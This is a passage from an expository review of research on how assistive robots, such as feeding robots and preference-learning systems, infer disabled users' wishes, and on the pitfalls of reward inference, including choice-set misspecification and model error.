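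The 42 traced beliefs show that the system copies its own conclusions correctly. If the model had mistaken fear for weakness, the mistake would have passed into the tree and counted as a success. The therapists were in a better position to notice, since they judged whether the reasoning followed from what the person had said. One of their criticisms points the other way, however. They would have liked the system to adjust some settings from the diagnosis alone, before the person had commented. That could spare people some unpleasant moments, but it would also encourage the model to explain reactions by the diagnosis. (In a dementia project that a later section covers, therapists are themselves the source of the robot's goal.)

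The participants could have settled the question of reasons, but none of the five questions they rated was about reasons. They rated whether the speed, distance and announcements suited them, whether they understood the planned behaviour, and whether they would use such a robot. No robot had yet carried out their policies, so nobody had experienced the result. The researchers didn't check these policies against those from the other two methods, explaining that the comparisons were incomplete and that a questionnaire produces rigid values for particular situations. But the questionnaire took only about four minutes and recorded which speed people chose for each part of the task. Comparing that speed with the one in each person's tree would have been a simple test of whether the model had understood them.

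All ten participants could watch a video and comment on it by speaking or typing. On the Functional Independence Measure, where higher scores mean a person needs less help, they averaged 33.9 out of 35 for communication and social cognition and 48.1 out of 91 for movement and self-care. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who cannot explain themselves. Comments ranged from 4 to 226 words, and the shortest ones suggest what might happen with such people. The system produces a full set of trees however short the comment is, so after four words most of the policy has to come from the interview and the model's assumptions.

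### Whether people recognise their own preferences

Participants' approval is good evidence only if they can tell whether a robot is following their wishes. Canal, Torras and Alenyà (2021), in *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?*, tested this with 30 non-disabled adults aged 20 to 39. Robot arms brought an empty spoon to their mouths, put a shoe on their foot and dressed them in a loose shirt that stood in for a jacket. Before each task, participants chose how much the robot should talk, one setting specific to the task, and whether the robot should move at a "slow" or "quick" speed, neither of which they had seen.

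The robot did each task twice. For two of the three tasks, it followed the person's choices once and deliberately different ones the other time. For the third, it ignored their choices both times. Participants then said which run had used their preferences, or that they weren't sure. They were right 72% of the time, and least often for feeding (67%), where, for safety reasons, the robot's speeds differed less. Their most common mistake was believing that one run had followed their preferences when neither had, even though the researchers had warned them this could happen.

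The study also addresses whether following stated preferences improves assistance. Participants agreed more strongly that the robot was more pleasant "when it was using the preferences" after tasks in which one run had used their choices (4.02 out of 5) than after tasks in which neither had (3.27). But the question assumed that one run had used them, so people who guessed wrong about which run it was were rating the wrong one as more pleasant. In the other run, the robot also did something different from what they had asked for. The result therefore suggests that people dislike having their choices contradicted, but it doesn't show whether those choices work better than a sensible default.

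People may also think a robot that is still learning is ignoring their answers if it chooses its questions only to gain information. For example, it may keep offering fast approaches to someone who has already ranked slow ones higher. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) introduced a method that draws options from a region that moves towards what the person has ranked highly, then selects ones different enough to tell apart. Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 used it to teach a robot arm how to hand over objects and a small social robot how to gesture. They rated how much the robot had changed in response to them at 5.18 on a scale from 0 to 8, compared with 4.48 for the method based only on information gain, and ranked the new method best overall.

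In simulations with eight features to learn, pure information gain recovered the preferences about as well as the new method, so a robot can learn without the person noticing. With 32 features, the new method learned more. The user study measured only people's impressions, which can be wrong, as Canal and colleagues' participants showed.

### Rules tested against later decisions

Checking whether the person accepts what the robot does next is a stronger form of confirmation. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) builds this check into CLIPR, a system that learns rules from short conversations. CLIPR uses a language model to search sample tasks for differences that might matter to the person, such as whether a drink is hot or cold, and to ask about those the conversation hasn't settled. The model then writes a numbered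 list of rules.

Because the rules are in plain language, a reader can see where they differ from the conversation. One user in the paper's example asked for no caffeine after 2 pm, but the resulting rule says to avoid caffeinated drinks "after lunch", so this person might not get a coffee at 1 pm.

CLIPR guards against such errors by having the person accept or reject each decision. When the share of accepted decisions drops unusually far below its past average, the model checks whether the rules are at fault and may generate a new question for the person. CLIPR adopts a revised rule only if it does at least as well as the old one on decisions the person has already judged. In a test with a simulated user who gave deliberately misleading answers, this safeguard blocked 25 of 33 proposed changes.

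Thirty people aged 18 to 30 tried CLIPR on written kitchen scenarios. It chose the preferred action 84.0% of the time in familiar kinds of situation and 87.3% in new ones. A method that kept the raw conversation instead of rules scored 69.5% and 85.3%, so the rules made almost no difference in new situations. All but one participant agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately. The larger benchmark tests used invented preference profiles and a language model in the role of the user.

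The safeguard assumes that preferences stay the same. If a woman has accepted ten cold drinks and now wants hot tea, a rule favouring hot drinks would get all ten earlier decisions wrong, so CLIPR could reject it. The safeguard also assumes that people speak up when the robot gets something wrong. If someone accepts whatever the robot brings, CLIPR would have no recorded mistakes and little reason to ask again.

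## Feeding robots in homes and at shared tables

People who eat with a robot at home find problems that nobody anticipated. Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) built FEAST, a robot arm that feeds people, holds their drinks and wipes their mouths, and their paper, *FEAST*, describes how two people used it at home. One of them, a woman with multiple sclerosis, set the robot to wait 100 seconds before fetching another bite so that she could talk to a guest. She spent the meal watching the countdown while trying to follow the conversation, and decided to set a much longer wait next time.

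### Requests made in advance

The researchers first held 90-minute video calls with 21 people who need help with eating. Two were community researchers, disabled people who had worked with the team since November 2022 and are co-authors of the paper. The other 19 were between 20 and 62 years old and had conditions such as cerebral palsy, muscular dystrophy and spinal cord injury. The participants, whose caregivers could join the calls, watched videos of the robot in different situations and discussed what they would need from it.

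They made 46 types of request, and some wanted opposite things. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as it could until it got close to their head. Another, who has a tracheostomy (a surgical opening in the windpipe), has to eat slowly. One wanted the robot to choose the bites when other people were at the table, while another said pressing a switch and then waiting would feel like losing control. Several expected their wishes to change, during the day as they got tired or over the years as their illness progressed.

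The researchers count 36 of the 46 types that FEAST can handle, compared with 17 for the University of Washington system described below. Most of the people who made these requests had only seen the robot on video, so the list shows what they expected to want.

### From a spoken request to a new setting

FEAST stores each skill, such as picking up a bite, as a behaviour tree, which is a branching plan of actions and checks. The trees contain settings with fixed limits. For example, when the robot picks up food, its speed can be low, medium or high, and it can wait between 5 and 100 seconds before continuing by itself. Like the system for people with paralysis in the previous section, FEAST uses a language model to turn remarks into rules, but with FEAST the person can make a request during the meal and see the result at the next bite.

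1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, converts the request into changes to the trees. "Always move as fast as possible" would change the speed in several of them.
2. A program checks that the changes refer to settings that exist. If not, it sends the error back to the model, which can try again up to three times.
3. A second check rejects any value outside the limits. It allows only three kinds of new step: a pause, a wait for a gesture, and a retreat of the arm, which is possible only from positions the researchers have tested.
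4. The language model writes a short summary of what has changed, and the person reads it on a tablet or phone.

The checks in steps 2 and 3 restrict what a misunderstood request can do, but they cannot detect the misunderstanding. The woman with multiple sclerosis once asked to use a button to end a transfer "when taking a sip". The model also applied the button to food and face wipes, and the limits allowed this. She noticed because the summary listed all three. She then asked the system how else she could end a transfer and, after several attempts, got sensors for food and the button for sips and wipes. Step 4 therefore serves as confirmation by the one person who knows what the request meant.

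The language model answers questions like hers from the current trees and from logs of what the robot has done, what its sensors have detected and which safety checks have failed. Jenamani and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations can be wrong too, since a language model writes them. The explanations were also hard to reach, because users could open the question page only from the screen where they chose the next task. Over six meals, the two home users asked the researchers 20 questions, many of which the system could have answered. One user forgot which gesture the robot was waiting for and couldn't look it up while a tool was at his mouth, so he suggested putting a small display on the gripper.

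Safety limits can also block a harmless preference. The longest wait FEAST allows before picking up food is 100 seconds, the same value the woman chose for the pause between bites. If the same limit applied to that pause, she could not have set the longer one she wanted without the developers' help.

### Six meals in two homes

In January 2025, the two community researchers each used FEAST to eat three meals at home. The woman can lean forward to take a bite. The man has a spinal cord injury and can barely move his head and neck, so the robot has to put food inside his mouth. The table gives examples of what they changed.

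| Situation | The woman | The man |
|---|---|---|
| Only eating | Feeding as fast as possible | No "continue" pages on the screen |
| Watching television | Strawberries dipped deeper into the cream | No talking by the robot |
| Eating with a researcher | Arm retreats after every bite | Robot starts when he holds his mouth open |

Seating explains one of these differences. The woman's companion sat to her right, across from the robot, so the arm got in the way. The man's companion sat opposite him, and he said he sometimes forgot about the robot. A questionnaire about eating in company could have predicted this difference only if it included a question about seating.

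Some wishes became clear only when the robot got something wrong. FEAST treated a nod as the sign that someone had finished drinking, but the woman's head tipped down when she leaned towards the straw, so the robot took the drink away too early. She replaced the nod with the button. She also wanted more ranch dressing on her potato wedges than on her chicken, but FEAST had only one setting for dipping, so she had to keep changing it between bites.

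Both users felt they had more control and independence with the robot than with their caregivers. Their average NASA-TLX workload scores were 22 and 7 out of 100, compared with a reference value of 37 from earlier research. The researchers caution that other people may find the system more demanding, since these two had followed its development. Researchers had to step in 18 times during the six meals, often because of a network fault. In a later test, an occupational therapist who had not worked on FEAST preferred the personalised version to the default in all ten scenarios. However, the therapist had invented the scenarios and did not need help with eating.

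The two users had discussed FEAST with its designers for over two years, so their experience is weak evidence that it would suit a stranger. But they still found new things to change once they ate with it, even after discussing it for far longer than any interview would last. This strengthens the case for learning what people want as they use a robot.

### Ten meals in five days

At the University of Washington, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues instead designed a feeding robot that users adjust through menus (*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*). Users try out each change straight away and can steer the arm themselves if the automatic movements fail.

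Six people with motor impairments first ate one meal each in a campus cafeteria, office or conference room. Their usability ratings ranged from an F to an A+. A typical bite took between 1 minute and almost 2½ minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. The slowest user controlled his phone by voice, so he couldn't send the robot away while he was chewing or anyone was talking. If a robot had estimated his preferred pace from his meal, the estimate would have reflected the limits of voice control rather than his preference. The researchers had left out most of the customisation features, so the campus meals provide little evidence about which settings people would change.

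One of the six, a 43-year-old man with a spinal cord injury who had helped design the system, then used it at home for two meals a day over five days. He alternated between days in bed and days in his wheelchair, and the light, the plate and his own position varied. He began every meal by checking whether the earlier settings still worked:

- He moved the arm's starting point to wherever the plate was.
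- He adjusted its resting position until the arm stayed well clear of his computer.
- He tried different positions for the camera until it found his face reliably. Once, when reflections from his forehead confused it, he had a caregiver put a cap on his head.
- When the camera still failed, he chose a resting position from which a single button press brought the fork to his mouth.

He also wanted the fork to approach from below his eyes, but no setting achieved this, so his final settings had it approach at eye level, which he disliked. A robot would therefore be wrong to treat those settings as his favourite.

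He met three of the five goals he had named before the study: eating in front of the television, alongside a caregiver, and while a caregiver did other work. He did not manage to eat breakfast or a snack while working, because he types by dictation, which he can't do while chewing, and he couldn't read while watching the robot. By the end of the week he had come to think that food was "worth your attention".

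He may have made this change because he discovered that he valued an unhurried meal, or because he gave up on something the robot could not do. He also said that without the researchers there, he would have left the plate out all day and taken a bite every half hour, "guilt-free" because nobody would be waiting for him. If so, he still wanted to eat while working, and the study prevented it. A robot that updated his reward function from that week's behaviour alone could not tell which explanation was right.

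A single laboratory session would not have shown that he alternated between bed and wheelchair, or that he felt rushed at breakfast and enjoyed dinner more. It would also have missed his caregivers' patience, which he expected to affect whether he kept using the robot. He thought it reasonable for them to feed him instead if setting up the robot took too long. However, five days are too few to show how wishes change as an illness progresses or the novelty wears off. The study is good evidence that one person's preferences vary, but because it had only one participant, it is weak evidence of what other users would prefer.

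### When an open mouth is not a request

Many feeding robots wait for the person to open their mouth before bringing the food closer. This works less well at a shared table, because people also open their mouths to talk.

Suppose a man wants a bite at 20% of the robot's checks, and his mouth is open at 95% of the checks when he wants one. If he eats alone and his mouth is open at only 2% of the other checks, the probability that he wants a bite when his mouth is open is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.016), or 92%. If he is talking to someone, his mouth is still open at 95% of the checks when he wants a bite, but also at 30% of the others, so the probability falls to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.24), or 44%. The robot should therefore trust an open mouth much less when he is in company.

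The man who used FEAST avoided the problem by creating his own gesture, holding his mouth open for longer than speech requires. To create a gesture, a user records a few examples of it and a few of other movements, and a language model writes a small program that tells them apart. The woman did not need a new gesture because the standard detector responded only when she opened her mouth very wide, so she could talk without setting it off.

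*WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) compared the open-mouth signal with two other ways of timing bites. Fifteen people aged 19 to 28 without motor impairments sat in a wheelchair, with straps restricting their movement, and ate three bites with each method. They did this once alone and once while talking with a researcher about topics such as pets and films. The table shows how many found the timing appropriate.

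| When the robot brings the food | Alone | In company |
|---|---|---|
| When the person opens their mouth | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Every 45 seconds | 8 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| When wearable sensors suggest they are ready | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

Padmanabha and colleagues report that the open-mouth method interrupted conversation because participants had to turn to the camera on the robot's arm and open their mouths for every bite. The robot then completed its approach without checking again, so someone who had been ready a few seconds earlier could be mid-sentence when the food arrived. The problems they report do not include unwanted bites triggered by talking.

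The fixed interval did better in company, probably because 45 seconds is a long wait for someone with nothing else to do but passes quickly in conversation. The wearable sensors beat the open-mouth signal in company by only two people out of 15, which could easily be chance. The rankings favored the sensors more clearly, with thirteen people putting them first when eating alone and ten in company.

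### Timing bites by chewing and talking

The wearable method uses a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone against the throat. The sensor picks up head movements and chewing, and the microphone picks up swallowing and speech but not other people's voices. From each second of data, a small neural network predicts ŷ, the number of seconds until the next bite, and the robot applies a simple rule twice a second:

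move if ŷ ≤ τ, otherwise stop

The threshold τ (tau) sets how assertive the robot is. If τ is 6 seconds and the prediction is 5, the robot moves towards the mouth. If the person starts talking and the prediction rises to 8, it stops where it is. With τ at 4, it would not have moved. The person can interrupt a bite just by talking, which the open-mouth method doesn't allow.

The network learned from 14 people without impairments. Six moved the robot towards their mouths by holding down a button. For the other eight, a researcher secretly held the button and looked for cues that caregivers use, such as chewing, talking or a glance at the robot. More than half of the training sessions therefore show when an observer thought people were ready.

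The predictions are only slightly better than guessing. They were off by 2.8 seconds on average, compared with 3.3 seconds for always predicting the average time. With τ at 6, the robot's decisions to move or stop matched those of people who controlled it themselves 67% of the time. A robot that always moved would have matched 40% of the time, so one that never moved would have matched about 60%. The researchers point out that several moments can suit the same bite, so a mismatch won't necessarily bother anyone. That would explain why people were happy with such imprecise timing, but it also means their approval doesn't show that the system can tell when someone wants food.

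It was also not designed to tell whether someone wants more food. Every example in the training data leads up to another bite. In practice trials, participants learned that speaking, chewing and large head movements paused the robot, while keeping fairly still let it continue. A person who sits quietly after having had enough, or the silent woman with dementia from the first section, may therefore look ready for the next bite.

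Open mouths caused the opposite problem here. Some people opened their mouths as the food came near, and the movement made the robot stop. For the next study, the researchers had the robot complete its approach once it was within 5 centimetres of the mouth. This solved the problem, but a person who changes their mind within that distance can no longer pause the robot by talking or turning away.

In that next study, a man with a spinal cord injury and a woman with multiple sclerosis tried the sensors at home, eating six bites alone and six in company. He chose the least assertive setting and she chose the most assertive, and both found the timing appropriate. She complained that caregivers offer her food while she is talking or watch the television instead of her, and called the robot "way better". Both had used FEAST in an earlier study, and their diagnoses and equipment match those of that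 study's two community researchers, so they are almost certainly the same people. The home studies of FEAST and WAFFLE should therefore count as evidence from only two people, who already knew the robot well. They did not try the other two timing methods in this study, so it does not show whether they would have preferred the sensors to a gesture of their own.

### How much control people want

The user who helped start the Washington project had long let only his mother feed him. He hoped that with a robot "it would be me feeding me". He died a few months before the first planned home study, and a friend who continued his work ate the ten meals.

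Other research suggests that people can feel less in control when a robot does more for them. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020) found that people with mobility impairments did not prefer a partly autonomous feeding robot to one with little autonomy. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), people performed better when a robot took over more of a task, but their sense of agency, the feeling of being in control, decreased. A robot that learns only from successful bites would not detect this decrease.

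The trade-off can sometimes be avoided. In the WAFFLE experiment, participants felt about as much in control with the sensors as when they opened their mouths for each bite, and more in control than with the fixed interval. They could stop the robot without having to start it, which may have been the control they cared about.

People also want control over some things and not others. The man in the Washington study, who was the researchers' most experienced user, liked adjusting the arm's positions. But when they showed him the robot's model of the furniture and people around it, which it uses to avoid collisions, he told them to "totally automate that". Nanavati and colleagues still conclude that users must be able to customise this model. That may be necessary, since their system offered only a few ready-made versions.

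Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026), in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, asked six disabled people to imagine eating out with a robot. Participants described scenes such as a family dinner or a business lunch, and an image generator turned them into storyboards. Participants wanted high-level control and felt that too much automation could be restrictive. For example, the robot might raise a glass for them, but only when they told it to. One person would press buttons on a good day but want more help when tired. Another hoped that a robot could one day tell from her thoughts that she wanted coffee. She would then not have to ask, but she would also lose the chance to reconsider.

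They disagreed about whether the robot should go unnoticed by everyone else, introduce itself or join in the conversation. They also disagreed about whether the person, a rental company or the restaurant should own it. None of them ate with a robot during the study, so their answers have the same weakness as the requests collected for FEAST. Similarly, the man in the Washington study had expected to be able to work while he ate.

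One participant thought that the disabled person should give the commands, but that an aide could correct the robot if it made a mistake or "better interpret what the person meant". Kashyap and colleagues recommend that robots allow caregivers to take over quickly when something goes wrong. Letting an aide step in is useful when the robot has misheard someone, but riskier when it has understood correctly and the aide disagrees with the request, because the robot would need a way to tell whether the aide is correcting its mistake or overruling the user. A user who can speak could tell the robot what they meant, but someone who cannot speak would depend on the aide's interpretation.

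## When a robot takes "cannot" for "does not want"

A robot that cannot rely on a person's words can still watch what the person does. Suppose a woman takes the plastic cup on the table at three meals and never the glass on the high shelf. The robot initially assigns a 50% probability to the cup being worth one reward point more to her than the glass, and 50% to the reverse. Under the exponential choice model from the first section, with β at 1, she takes the one she prefers with probability 0.73 and the other with probability 0.27. Three cups in a row are therefore about 20 times as likely if she prefers the cup as if she prefers the glass, so the robot raises its probability that she prefers the cup to 95%.

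This calculation assumes that she could have taken the glass. If she can't reach the shelf, she takes the cup with probability 1 whichever she prefers, so taking it three times is no evidence of her preference, and the robot's belief should stay at 50%. Researchers call the options a person could have taken their choice set. Here the robot wrongly includes the glass in hers, so it mistakes the limits of her reach for a preference. The eye-level fork setting in the University of Washington's home study could have misled a robot in the same way.

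A robot can also allow for the possibility that the glass is out of reach. If it starts out 50% sure of that, seeing her take the cup three times raises its belief that she prefers the cup to only 58%, but raises its belief that she cannot reach the glass to 83%. After ten times, the figures are 51% and 98%. With β at 1, even someone who preferred the cup would take the glass about one time in four if she could reach it, so never taking it suggests that she can't.

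Watching more meals like these would therefore not reveal whether she prefers the glass or the cup. Asking her might, and so might putting the glass on the table next to the cup, as long as she notices the glass and can lift it.

### Giving people credit for what they cannot show

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe the same mistake in robots that learn from demonstrations. In their example, a person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but even their best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard way of inferring a reward function from behaviour, usually compares this attempt with every path the arm could have taken, including those that spill nothing. Since the person seems to have rejected all the better paths, the robot infers that they wanted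 to spill the coffee.

The proposed remedy is to assume a much smaller choice set. The robot compares the demonstration only with similar or simpler ones, which the person could presumably also have managed. It generates them in three ways:

- It adds small random disturbances to the path, like those from pressing the joystick slightly the wrong way.
- It looks for a similar path that needs fewer joystick commands.
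- It looks for a similar path on which the commands change less from one moment to the next.

These alternatives spill even more coffee than the person did, so the real attempt now counts as evidence that they wanted the cup upright. The robot doesn't have the person's difficulty with the joystick, so it can then carry the cup level.

Jonnavittula and Losey also compare the worst outcome of each kind of error, assuming that people always pick the best option they have. A robot that overestimates the choice set can become certain of the wrong reward function, while one that underestimates it can fail to learn anything. The researchers considered having the robot wait for people to demonstrate everything they can do, but this takes too long because people are trying to show what they want. If someone can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and β is 5, the robot has at most a 29%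 chance of seeing the cup turned over at least once in 50 demonstrations.

In the user study, ten students with an average age of 22 steered a seven-joint arm with a joystick that moved in only two directions. They had to drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle, stack a marker and carry coffee. The researchers made each task impossible to demonstrate properly. Participants couldn't rotate the gripper around the obstacle, the arm moved erratically during stacking, and moving the coffee sideways also tilted it. After three to five demonstrations per task, the robot learned by comparing them with all possible paths, with randomly disturbed paths only, or with the full set of similar and simpler paths. The full set gave the most accurate estimate of the reward function and the best movements. Participants also rated it significantly higher than the other two.

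The study is good evidence that a robot can work out what a person wants despite a bad joystick. It is weaker evidence about disability, because the researchers imposed the same limits on everyone and reported no disabled participants. The remedy also assumes that every joystick command results from effort and intention, and that holding the joystick steady is easier than moving it. Both assumptions fit some disabled people badly. Someone with a tremor may find holding it steady the hardest thing of all. The robot would then compare their shaky path with a smoother one that they could not have produced, and might conclude that they prefer the shaky one.

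The remedy also would not settle whether she prefers the cup or the glass. The alternatives would be clumsier ways of taking the cup, so the robot's belief would stay at 50%. That is correct if she cannot reach the glass, but if she can and still takes the cup, the robot would be ignoring evidence that she prefers the cup.

### Which mistakes about the options do most harm

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the opposite advice, which is to assume a large choice set when in doubt. They point out that people may also lack an option because they don't notice it. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without seeing the cheaper packet, and a robot concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. For someone with memory loss, a glass in a closed cupboard may be as unavailable as one on a high shelf.

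The researchers classified errors by whether the person could take the best option and by how the robot's list of options differed from the real one. They simulated 24 cases of each type of error, in which people demonstrated routes across a grid with patches of lava. The table shows the average regret, which is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the real options. For scale, reaching the goal was worth 2 points.

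| Could the person take the best option? | The robot's list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds unavailable options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | 0.00 |
| No | Adds unavailable options | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

At least half of the cases of each type had no regret, because the robot's plan stayed the same or turned out equally good. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7 points. These happen when the person picks the best of some poor options, but the other options on the robot's list are all better, so the choice looks like the worst available. For example, a woman might like a glass best, then a plastic cup, then a paper cup. If she can reach only the plastic and paper cups, but the robot overlooks the paper cup and thinks she can reach the glass, it sees her take the plastic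 cup and wrongly concludes that she prefers it to the glass.

Freedman and colleagues recommend a large list because it makes this kind of error less likely. If the list includes everything the person could have done, it will normally include something worse than what they chose. But this works only if the person had at least two options. The woman in the example can reach only one cup, so adding the glass to the list makes her only possible choice look like the worst. People with severe disabilities may often be in this position, and Jonnavittula and Losey's smaller list is safer for them.

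The two papers also disagree about confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a list that is too long makes a robot overconfident, whereas in Freedman and colleagues' simulations it tended to make the robot underconfident. The proof assumes that people always choose the best option they have. If they sometimes choose another, the robot can become either overconfident or underconfident. Suppose the robot's list contains one plastic cup and one glass. If she takes the cup once, the robot's belief that she prefers plastic rises to 73%. If the list also includes a second, identical cup that she cannot reach, the same choice raises that belief to only 67%, because, as far as the robot knows, someone who likes plastic might have taken the other cup.

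Freedman and colleagues also prove that, under two conditions, these errors do no harm on average. The person must make the same choice from either list, and the robot must be as likely to add options as to leave them out. Each harmful error is then balanced by an opposite error that helps equally. The second condition is unlikely to hold in care, where a robot designed around non-disabled people will usually err by adding options that the person doesn't have.

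If the person does something that is not on the robot's list, the robot can detect that the list is wrong and fall back on cautious behaviour. The woman with the cup only does things that are on the list, so the robot can't detect its error this way. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots could also check their lists with the person, which in her case might mean asking whether she can reach the shelf before asking what she likes.

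### When small errors matter

A wrong choice set is one way for a robot's model of a person to be wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examine how accurate the whole model has to be for the inferred reward function to be reliable. They show that, when there is a continuous range of actions, even a tiny error in the model can make the inferred reward function very wrong. For any set of observations, they can construct an imaginary person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward function is very far from the inferred one. This person's behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions the robot happened to observe, which the researchers consider unlikely in practice.

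Their optimistic result limits the average error in the inferred reward function:

average squared error ≤ (2 / c) · D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for each action are from the person's real ones. The number c measures how strongly the probability of the observed behaviour depends on the reward function. A smaller D lowers the limit on the error, so better models of people lead to better estimates of what they want.

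The limit assumes that the observations single out one reward function and that behaviour responds to rewards in a regular way called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for one option makes another less attractive, raising it further must not make the other attractive again. The researchers found a simple navigation problem that violates the second assumption.

Even when both assumptions hold, the limit can be too loose to help. Suppose a woman likes two cups equally but takes the one on her stronger side 55% of the time. A robot that doesn't know about her stronger side has to treat the difference as a preference, so it infers a reward difference of ln(0.55/0.45) / β, where ln is the natural logarithm. With β at 1, this is 0.2 points. If the designer assumes that her choices are mostly random and sets β at 0.1, it is 2 points. D is 0.005 in both cases, but 2/c is about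 8 in the first and 800 in the second. A slight habit can therefore look like a strong preference when the designer considers a person's choices unreliable.

Hong and colleagues also used a game in which ten people tried to land a spacecraft on the moon to test how the accuracy of the player model affects the inferred reward function. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had flown far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of the real players' behaviour into a model of a nearly perfect player, the inferred reward function became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but each step moved the model directly towards the players' real behaviour, whereas designers who correct one part of a model may get another part wrong.

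Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that observations rarely single out one reward function in practice. They also object to measuring error as the distance between two sets of numbers. A reward function that gives the cup 0.01 and the glass 0 is very close to one that gives the cup 0 and the glass 0.01, but they lead the robot to opposite choices. A reward function that gives the cup 100 and the glass 0 is far from one that gives the cup 1 and the glass 0, but both lead the robot to choose the cup. Using a measure based on how reward functions rank possible plans, Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model can still lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

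In the high-shelf example, the model's error is large. If the woman prefers the glass, the robot expects her to take the cup 27% of the time, but she takes it every time. With an error this large, the optimistic result guarantees little.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

It may seem that a robot could avoid these errors by learning the person's limitations and wishes together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never separate the two. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which is whatever turns wishes into actions, including all the person's mistakes. The woman's cups then have at least three explanations:

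- She wants the cup and does what gets her what she wants.
- She wants the glass and always does the opposite of what would get it.
- She wants nothing in particular and takes the cup regardless.

All three predict that she will take the cup, and can still do so after a carer puts the glass next to it. Moving the glass is therefore informative only if we assume that people tend to take what they want. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the behaviour the robot has observed. Without an assumption about how the woman's behaviour relates to what she wants, the robot could not work out what she wants even if it knew exactly what she would do in every possible situation.

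The obvious reply is that the second and third explanations are far-fetched and a robot should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue as follows:

1. Every explanation must be enough to work out the person's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour.
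2. "She wants to do exactly what she does" adds almost nothing to such a description, so it is among the shortest explanations.
3. An explanation that people would find reasonable has to specify which mistakes she makes, when and how badly, so it is probably longer.
4. Reversing both her wishes and her planning takes only two minus signs. "She wants the opposite and always acts against her own interests" is therefore about as short as the reasonable explanation.

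The third step is the weakest, and the researchers call it a conjecture. If behaviour comes from wishes and imperfect planning, the shortest description of it may already contain both. The reasonable explanation would then be as short as the competing ones, but the robot still couldn't tell from length which one to believe.

One could also challenge the fourth step, but the argument's main conclusion would still hold. A common way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so if the two minus signs took ten bits, the reversed explanation would be about 1,000 times less likely. But which explanation is longer depends on the programming language, and the reversed one could be shorter in a language built around minimising. The robot's estimate of what the woman wants would then depend on an arbitrary technical convention.

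A robot can predict someone's behaviour well and still have little idea what they want. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which a neural network learned to infer both the rewards and the planning of simulated people moving around a grid. When these people planned perfectly, using the inferred rewards to plan a perfect route would have earned 88.5% of the possible reward if the network started out assuming near-perfect planning, and 2.6% if it started without that assumption. Yet the network without the assumption was better at predicting what they would do in new grids (72% of actions against 64%).

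The 2.6% was also the same for all 12 types of simulated person, including short-sighted and overconfident ones. This suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on what these people did, and that the network explained their behaviour almost entirely through planning. This is similar to explaining the woman's behaviour by assuming that she wants nothing in particular.

Robots can still learn what people want, but they need at least one assumption that doesn't come from observing behaviour, such as that people usually try to get what they want and sometimes fail. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and point out that people constantly make them about each other. People also differ in which ones they make. The nurses in the first section reacted differently to a shut mouth because they made different assumptions about it.

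### Modelling a known limitation

According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers have tried to improve models of people either by adding details by hand or by learning them from data. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) takes the first approach. Its model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue whatever is available now. The model divides the value of something d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures the person's impatience.

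In one example, someone eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On the way to the café, they take a long detour that avoids passing a doughnut shop. A model that assumes good planning infers that they prefer doughnuts, because they chose them more often. The researchers' model gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café, since the detour looks like an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed. In another example, someone walks past a closed noodle shop on the way to the café. The researchers' model allows for the possibility that they wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

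These are modest probabilities, and the person in the examples was invented. Agreement with human judges shows that the model's conclusions are somewhat like people's, but not that either are right. The approach also works only if the designer has listed the right limitation and given it a realistic probability. This is feasible for tremor, because someone can measure how much a hand shakes, but harder for false beliefs, because there are so many possible ones. If a man keeps going to the wrong cupboard because his glasses were there in his previous home, the designer needs to have included the possibility that he might believe he still lives there.

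### Learning the limitation from data

Shah and colleagues wanted to avoid listing biases in advance. Both their methods assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. One also assumes that the person plans fairly well. The other learns how the person plans from tasks where the researchers already know what the person wants, then uses this to infer what the person wants in other tasks.

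| Assumption about the simulated people | Share of possible reward earned |
|---|---|
| They plan perfectly | 67% |
| Their choices follow the exponential model | 80% |
| They plan fairly well, and the details come from data | 86% |
| Their planning is learnable from tasks with known goals | 90% |

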